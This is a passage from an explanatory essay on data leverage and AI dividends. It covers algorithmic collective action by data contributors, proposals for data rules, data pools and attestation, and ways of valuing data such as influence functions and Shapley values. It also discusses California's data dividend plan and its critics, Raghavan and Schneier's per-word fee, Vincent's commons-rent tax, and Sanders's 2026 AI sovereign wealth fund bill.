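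In a 2025 study, Aditya Karan, Vincent and Karrie Karahalios found that when two groups try to influence the same system, one group's campaign can undermine the other's. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, worked out conditions under which each group can expect to succeed. They studied groups that edit their own data so that a classifier (a system that sorts items into categories) learns to link some feature with a chosen label.

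Suppose one group supplies 2% of a classifier's training data, another supplies 3%, and both add the same feature to all their data. If they want different labels, the smaller group loses by one percentage point. If they want the same label, their data adds up to 5%. This leaves out sampling error and everyone else's data, which may favor another label. Coalitions with conflicting demands face a similar, though not identical, problem when negotiating a contract, because a company can deal with the one that asks for less.

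### Clearer rules for data

Vincent uses the term "data rules" for the laws, norms and market practices that determine who may use data and how. Under the rules he wants, creators could choose standard contracts with separate terms for training a model, retrieving a document to answer a question, and evaluating a system. The contracts would also cover payment, credit, termination, and whether anyone may train another model on the outputs. Audits and technical controls would help with enforcement, and a new agency might settle disputes quickly. Coalitions would gain bargaining power because a company could no longer ignore a refusal and scrape the data anyway.

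He argues that most AI companies should want such rules too, because they sell text that rivals can copy as easily as they copied everyone else's. In his invented example, an American lab could lose $5 billion in contracts to a cheaper model that a competitor distilled from the lab's own. New rules would cost the lab $2 billion for past scraping and $1 billion for next year's data. If the rules saved all the contracts, the lab would come out $2 billion ahead.

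That depends on the rules working almost everywhere. With the same numbers, the lab loses money unless the rules save more than 60% of the threatened contracts. Vincent acknowledges that US rules alone would push training to other countries. A lab would do even better if the law protected its outputs while letting it scrape for free. Vincent concedes that any company would like such an exemption, and that a company expecting to win outright has little reason to support stricter rules.

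Paying for data is also easier for the richest companies, so the rules could strengthen the firms they were meant to restrain. Vincent wants to keep a clearly marked data commons that anyone may train on, and he and his colleagues suggest licenses that restrict only market leaders. He also wants people to remain free to share their work openly, and says any rules that Wikipedia would violate are probably bad.

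### A data pool with conditions

People could start setting conditions before governments adopt new rules. In *Data Flywheels and Public AI*, Vincent (2025) describes software that lets people opt in to contributing data for AI that serves the public. He calls it a flywheel because better data should improve public AI and attract more contributions. *The OpenWebUI Action MVP* describes the prototype, in which people choose a license, state whether AI developers may train on their data, and decide how the public record should name them. After a chat, they can preview exactly what they would share before agreeing.

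Contributors could attach further conditions, such as payment or a developer's compliance with a particular safety policy. In *Flywheels and Bargaining Power*, Vincent explains that the pool would make strikes easier because people contribute deliberately and can strike by sharing nothing new. For example, speakers of a rare language could pause their contributions, or allow developers to use new ones only for evaluation, until the developers met a demand.

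People who join a data strike can't take back data they released under an irrevocable license or stop others from copying what is already public. A safety condition works only if developers agree to honor it or a law or contract forces them to. The pool would also need data that companies can't get from their own users, which favors rare languages and expert knowledge over everyday chats.

### Attestation

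In April 2026 Vincent proposed using attestations to make people's involvement valuable even when anyone can copy their data. An attestation is a verifiable record of who contributed what to an AI system and how. A doctor might attest that she wrote a textbook chapter and agreed to its use in training a medical chatbot, or that she reviewed 100 of the chatbot's answers and found that they met the standard of care. Other attestations could show which model produced an answer and which software developers built on it.

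A rival could scrape the textbook or imitate the chatbot's answers, but it couldn't truthfully claim that the doctor had agreed to take part or had checked the rival's product. If hospitals wanted that assurance, the developer would need doctors' cooperation for each new version, and a guild could negotiate the terms. Vincent sees evaluation as the best place to start because it already attracts more attention and funding than efforts to document training data.

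The doctors' bargaining power would depend on how much buyers cared where the training data came from. Vincent admits that people might accept a chatbot trained on dubious data if top doctors approved of its answers. Developers could also manipulate the records, for instance by adding doctors' social media posts to the training data so they could advertise more text from physicians. He thinks companies and public bodies are more likely than ordinary consumers to insist on attestations, and that insurers and regulators could require them. Without such demand, attestation would only add costs, and developers could keep scraping.

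## Should AI profits be paid back to the people whose data was used?

In his 2019 State of the State speech, California Governor Gavin Newsom said consumers should "share in the wealth that is created from their data". He asked his staff to develop a data dividend, meaning a payment or public benefit funded from companies' profits in return for data people have already contributed. Data strikes and collective bargaining work best on data that companies still need, but a dividend could also reward people for the reviews, photos and articles that went into existing systems.

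Newsom didn't say how to divide the money. A state could estimate what each person's data was worth and send individual checks, or tax companies and pay for things everyone uses. Vincent's simulations are mostly an argument against individual checks.

### What is one person's data worth?

Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, simulated individual payments for ten tasks, such as detecting spam and predicting people's incomes. They estimated how much each piece of data contributed to a model's performance, which is called data valuation, from how much the model's error would change if it had trained without that piece. Retraining a model hundreds of thousands of times would have been impractical, so they used influence functions, which estimate the change without retraining. The estimates tracked the results of actual retraining closely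 for the simplest type of model (a correlation of 0.93) but poorly for a neural network (0.24).

Some data makes a model worse, so its value is negative. Vincent and colleagues assumed that nobody would have to pay for supplying bad data, so they needed a formula to turn negative values into payments of zero or more, and they tried four. In this invented example, five people share $100, and the number after each name is the value of that person's data.

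| Formula | Ana (3) | Ben (1) | Cleo (−1) | Dev (−3) | Eli (−25) | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift: raise all values until the lowest is zero | $28 | $26 | $24 | $22 | $0 | 30 |
| Binning: the median and above get double | $25 | $25 | $25 | $12.50 | $12.50 | 19 |
| Clipping: count negative values as zero | $75 | $25 | $0 | $0 | $0 | 88 |
| Absolute value: drop the minus signs, then shift | $7 | $0 | $0 | $7 | $86 | 89 |

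The Gini index measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone gets the same, to 100, where one person gets everything. Here it is half the average gap between every pair of payments, as a percentage of the average payment.

Harmful data can be useful, even though paying Eli the most looks absurd. If a handwritten 7 with a bar through it causes a model to make errors, its developers learn that they need more examples like it.

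When each person in the simulations contributed one piece of data, the shift formula produced nearly equal payments. The clipping and absolute-value formulas gave a Gini index of around 80 on some tasks, about twice the 39.1 for US incomes. On the income task, a small group received 25 to 50 times the average payment.

The shift formula produces roughly equal payments because most of the differences the valuation measured barely affect them. It sets the value of one very harmful item to zero, which leaves everyone else far above zero and close together. Vincent and colleagues found hardly any difference between this formula and paying a fixed amount for each piece of data, which a government could do without access to anyone's model.

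Payments also differed by sex, age and race. On the income task, the absolute value formula gave men a median payment 2.5 times as high as women's. On a credit task, people under 40 got 1.5 times as much as older people. The models used facts that people mostly can't change about themselves, so Vincent and colleagues question whether such payments reward merit in any ordinary sense.

When people could contribute many items, as with Amazon and Yelp reviews, even a fixed fee per review led to very unequal payments, because a few people write most of the reviews. Adding up the effects of all of a person's reviews before applying the shift formula lowered the Gini index to 1.6 or less. But then a person who wrote hundreds of reviews earns about as much as someone who wrote one, which defeats the purpose of individual valuation.

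### How the assumed dataset size changes the answer

Measuring the effect of removing one person's data can also undervalue data that resembles someone else's. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time with no data, 80% of the time with Ana's or Ben's data alone, and 82% of the time with both. Removing either person's data lowers accuracy by only 2 points, so Ana and Ben get credit for 4 points in total, although their data together added 32.

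The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, avoids this by averaging over every order in which the data could be added. Ana's data adds 30 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, an average of 16. Ben's data also averages 16, so the two values add up to the full 32 points.

In *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends*, Vincent and Hecht (2023) used Beta Shapley, a variant of the Shapley value that lets the designer give more weight to how much data helps when added to a small dataset or to a large one. They worked in batches of 200 data points. When they emphasized small datasets, roughly like adding one point to 25 others, the most valuable point improved accuracy by a weighted average of 7.34 percentage points. When they emphasized larger datasets, roughly like adding one point to 175 others, the highest value was 0.7 percentage points.

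The data and the model were the same both times. The top value fell by about 90% because of diminishing returns, and neither number is wrong. Someone who expected a payment based on the first number could reasonably feel cheated by a payment based on the second, and a company funding the dividend would have good reason to prefer whichever number suited it.

Emphasizing large datasets narrowed the range of values but made the payments more unequal, probably in part because more people's data had a negative value. Whether unequal payments would worsen income inequality depends on who gets the large ones. Vincent and Hecht think richer people are more likely to get them, because computing technology often works less well for marginalized groups. They suggest that a designer could counteract this by valuing data by its effect on tests that emphasize how well a model serves disadvantaged people.

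### Valuing coalitions instead of individuals

Vincent and Hecht recommend valuing each data coalition's contribution as a whole. An exact Shapley calculation requires training a model on every combination of contributors, or 2^*c* training runs for *c* coalitions. Two coalitions need four runs: one with all the data, one with none, and one with each coalition's data alone. Ten coalitions need 1,024 runs, and a hundred individuals would need about 10^30.

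In the simulations, large coalitions also kept payments fairly equal and made the choice of formula matter less. Members could decide how to divide the money, but the coalition would then have to work out what each member's data is worth. A writers' coalition, for example, would have to decide whether a novelist deserves more than a blogger.

The savings help less with frontier models. If one training run cost $100 million, 1,024 runs would cost more than $100 billion, far more than most dividends could pay out. A company would have to use smaller models instead and hope the results also applied to the larger one.

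The evidence comes from very small models. Vincent and Hecht mostly used synthetic data with five features per item, simple classifiers and coalitions of equal size. They found similar patterns in a real dataset about forest cover, but that is weak evidence about chatbots. They also cite research at Anthropic that applied influence functions to language models and found that the outputs it examined drew on many training examples rather than one or a handful. That finding supports valuing data collectively but doesn't show how to do it.

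### California's plan to tax data-dependent companies

The California Data Dividends Working Group (2020), which scholars and practitioners formed in response to Newsom's speech, had already rejected individual payments, partly because of the 2019 simulations. Its members included Vincent and Hecht. The final version of its plan, the Berggruen Institute's *A Data Dividend that Works* (2021), argues that data gets most of its economic value from being combined, so a dividend should treat it as "our data" instead of "my data".

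The group proposed taxing companies according to how much they depend on people's data, measured roughly by their number of users, and also taxing sales of personal data. According to the Berggruen Institute, a threshold would limit the tax to the most data-dependent firms, and the money would go to public goods such as education, broadband and savings accounts for everyone. A new Data Relations Board would study the data economy and advise the state. Companies could earn tax credits by working with data cooperatives or by contributing non-personal data to public trusts.

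Counting users avoids the valuation problem almost entirely, because nobody has to work out whose photo improved which model. But it works better for a social network than for an AI lab, which can train on the whole public web before it has any customers.

### The case against data dividends

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued in 2020 that individual payments would be tiny. Facebook took in about $7 per user per quarter worldwide in 2019, or $28 a year, in revenue before costs. EFF expected a dividend of perhaps a few dollars a year. Castro and McQuinn (2019) also predicted tiny payments and warned that a dividend could end many free online services.

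EFF's deeper objection is that privacy is a right and shouldn't have a price. A small payment would most tempt people who need the money, and they may also have the most to lose from companies knowing more about them. The California group shared this worry, and its plan didn't ask anyone to sell their data. But a state that relies on a tax on data collection has a financial reason to let the collection continue, so the tax would need strong privacy laws alongside it.

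The journalist Edward Ongweso Jr. attacked a campaign by the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang to get people paid for their data. As Vincent and Hecht summarize his argument, the plan would give people a pittance and could entrench the power that companies already have. He contrasted it with broader dividends funded from company profits. That puts him fairly close to Vincent, who also prefers shared benefits. But a tax alone wouldn't answer the complaint about power, because companies could pay it and carry on as before.

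The American Action Forum's *A Dive Into Digital Dividends* (2019) rejects the idea that companies owe users anything. It argues that platforms and users create data together, that the data is worth little outside the platform, and that the platform should control it because its investment matters more. It cites a Wired editor who tried to sell his location, health and Facebook data and made 0.3 cents.

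The sale, like Zuckerberg's remark about creators, shows only how little one person's data is worth, but the California plan depends on the value of everyone's data combined.

The American Action Forum also argues that users already get their dividend in free services. It cites an estimate that Americans spend time worth $7.1 trillion a year on ad-supported media. The figure is based on the wages people could have earned in that time, so it doesn't measure the value of their data or how much of the benefit comes from any one platform. The argument is also weaker for AI than for social networks, because someone whose blog helped train a chatbot may never have used the chatbot. Vincent and Hecht accept that free services could count toward a dividend, but doubt that the public would necessarily consider this a good deal.

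### Equal payments to everyone

A government could avoid the difficulty of valuing each person's data by paying everyone the same amount. In *The AI Dividend*, Raghavan and Schneier (2023) proposed charging large technology companies a fee on everything their generative AI produces and dividing the money equally among US adults. The essay version on Schneier on Security instead proposes equal shares for every resident. It argues that tracing each person's contribution would be difficult and invasive, and that paying by the word would encourage people to produce endless drivel.

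The essay suggests a fee of $0.001 per word and predicts payments of a couple hundred dollars a year. To fund a $200 payment, AI would have to produce 200,000 words a year per recipient, or about 550 a day. That seemed like a lot in 2023 but seems less so now that AI agents write long chains of reasoning and code. However, the fee would make those agents expensive to run. If an agent wrote a million words while working on a difficult problem, the fee would be $1,000, regardless of the answer's value.

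An equal payment still involves a judgment about whose data counts. Vincent and Hecht point out that a dividend for Californians effectively values every resident's data at one and everyone else's at zero. Raghavan and Schneier reply to people abroad that their own governments can charge similar fees.

Their plan would also weaken data leverage. Companies that pay the fee would get a license to train on public data, within the limits of copyright law. People would gain a small income but lose much of their ability to refuse that use of their data.

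### Vincent's commons-rent tax

Vincent wants a dividend that keeps companies under pressure to negotiate. *AI Dividends Without Taxing Compute, Automation, or Equity* (Vincent, 2026) proposes a "presumptive commons-rent tax". Rent here means profit beyond what a company needs to stay in business. The tax presumes that a capable, profitable AI system owes part of its rents to the data commons, the shared information AI systems draw on, such as Wikipedia, open-source code and the public web. A company can lower its tax by showing that it got its data in other ways.

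It would work like this:

1. Auditors test how capable the company's AI system is. A more capable system faces a higher presumed tax rate, and the company has more to explain.
2. The company lists its training data and documents how it acquired each source, for instance by buying a license or making a deal with a data union.
3. It shows how much it used each source, and runs experiments that leave sources out or change the mix to find out which ones produced the system's abilities.
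4. Auditors decide how much of the data behind those abilities the company has accounted for. Vincent calls this "explained data".
5. The tax authority reduces the taxable amount accordingly, and the revenue goes into national funds or, ideally, a global one.

In Vincent's example, an AI system earns $10 billion a year in rents. If the presumed share is 50%, the company starts with a taxable base of $5 billion. It then shows that half of the relevant data came from licensed or otherwise approved sources, which cuts the base to $2.5 billion. At a tax rate of 20%, for instance, it would owe $500 million.

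Vincent presents the 50% as a placeholder and says that "we just need to pick some number". A presumed share of 20% would reduce the final base in his example from $2.5 billion to $1 billion. Data valuation can't settle the number, because the result depends on which inputs are counted. If an AI system is worthless unless it has both data and computing power, the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. If the researchers' ideas are counted as a third essential input, the share for data falls to a third. A legislature would have to choose the number, and AI companies would lobby over it.

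The experiments in step 3 bring back the problem of overlapping data. In the earlier example, Ana's data added 30 points if it came first and only 2 if it came after Ben's. If Ana's data is a licensed encyclopedia and Ben's is Wikipedia, the company will want to count the encyclopedia first. The rules would have to specify how to share the credit, but calculating exact shares would take far too much computation for a frontier model. Vincent accepts that attribution will always be imperfect and suggests starting with broad tiers of evidence.

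Auditing may be the hardest part. Vincent concedes that the plan fails if companies capture the auditors. Companies would also have a reason to make their systems look less capable in tests, or to buy overpriced licenses from their own subsidiaries. He wants strict rules on such deals and wants synthetic data to carry the same obligations as the data behind it. The attestations he proposed two months earlier could supply some of the records, but they wouldn't show how much a source contributed to a system's ability.

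There may also be little to tax, because a lab that spends everything it earns on its next model could report no rents, even if it had used the entire public web.

Vincent answers economists who worry about taxing progress by arguing that the tax targets unexplained capability and that companies can avoid it completely. But a company that trains mostly on the open web would still pay a higher tax rate for a better model. If companies avoid the tax by licensing data from publishers and platforms, the public fund gets nothing. Writers and users would then benefit only if they had enough bargaining power to claim a share of the license fees.

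### Sanders's plan for public ownership

Vincent was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had called for the public to own half of the largest AI companies. Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026, eleven days after Vincent's post. The statement from Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, gives much the same justification as the California report, that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge.

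The bill would impose a one-time tax of 50%, which companies would pay in stock. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of it each year would come to $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for everyone in the country. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's voting shares to block decisions it thought would hurt the public.

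| | Vincent's tax | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes | A share of yearly rents | Half of the company's stock, once |
| Can a company avoid it by licensing its data? | Yes | No |
| Does the public get a vote in the company? | No | Yes, through a commission |
| Who gets the money? | National funds or a global one | A US fund that pays everyone in the country |

Data is part of the justification for the bill but has little to do with its provisions. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that the bill also covers data centers, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics. A company that had licensed all its training data would still lose half its stock. But the bill doesn't require anyone to value data, and it addresses Ongweso's complaint about power more directly than anything Vincent has proposed.

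The tax would apply once a company's AI business passed $200 million in annual sales, and Newsday (2026) reported that this would include new companies. A start-up would owe nothing at $199 million in sales but half its stock at $201 million, so some start-ups would probably stay small or move abroad. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split them off.

The $1,000 payment is uncertain. AI companies that reinvest their profits may not pay dividends. The fund would then have to sell shares every year to raise the money, giving up some of its votes. Because the fund would own half of each company, its value and the public's payments would also fall if the companies lost value, although Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear those losses.

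Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government can't regulate AI companies neutrally if it owns a stake in them. He adds, as Leddy reports, that the funds in Norway and Alaska hold revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders would reply that the public's knowledge is a resource too. But people can learn from most of it without permission, which makes it awkward to charge for.

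A public stake has support beyond Sanders. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and Anthropic has called for national sovereign wealth funds. President Trump has also suggested that the government take equity in AI companies, but Fortune (2026) reported in June that the White House hadn't said how large a stake it wanted or what it would do with the equity. Vice President Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

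Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it. It was still a proposal at the end of July, when Schena (2026) wrote in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that such a fund would require many hard choices. The bill appears to have gone no further since.
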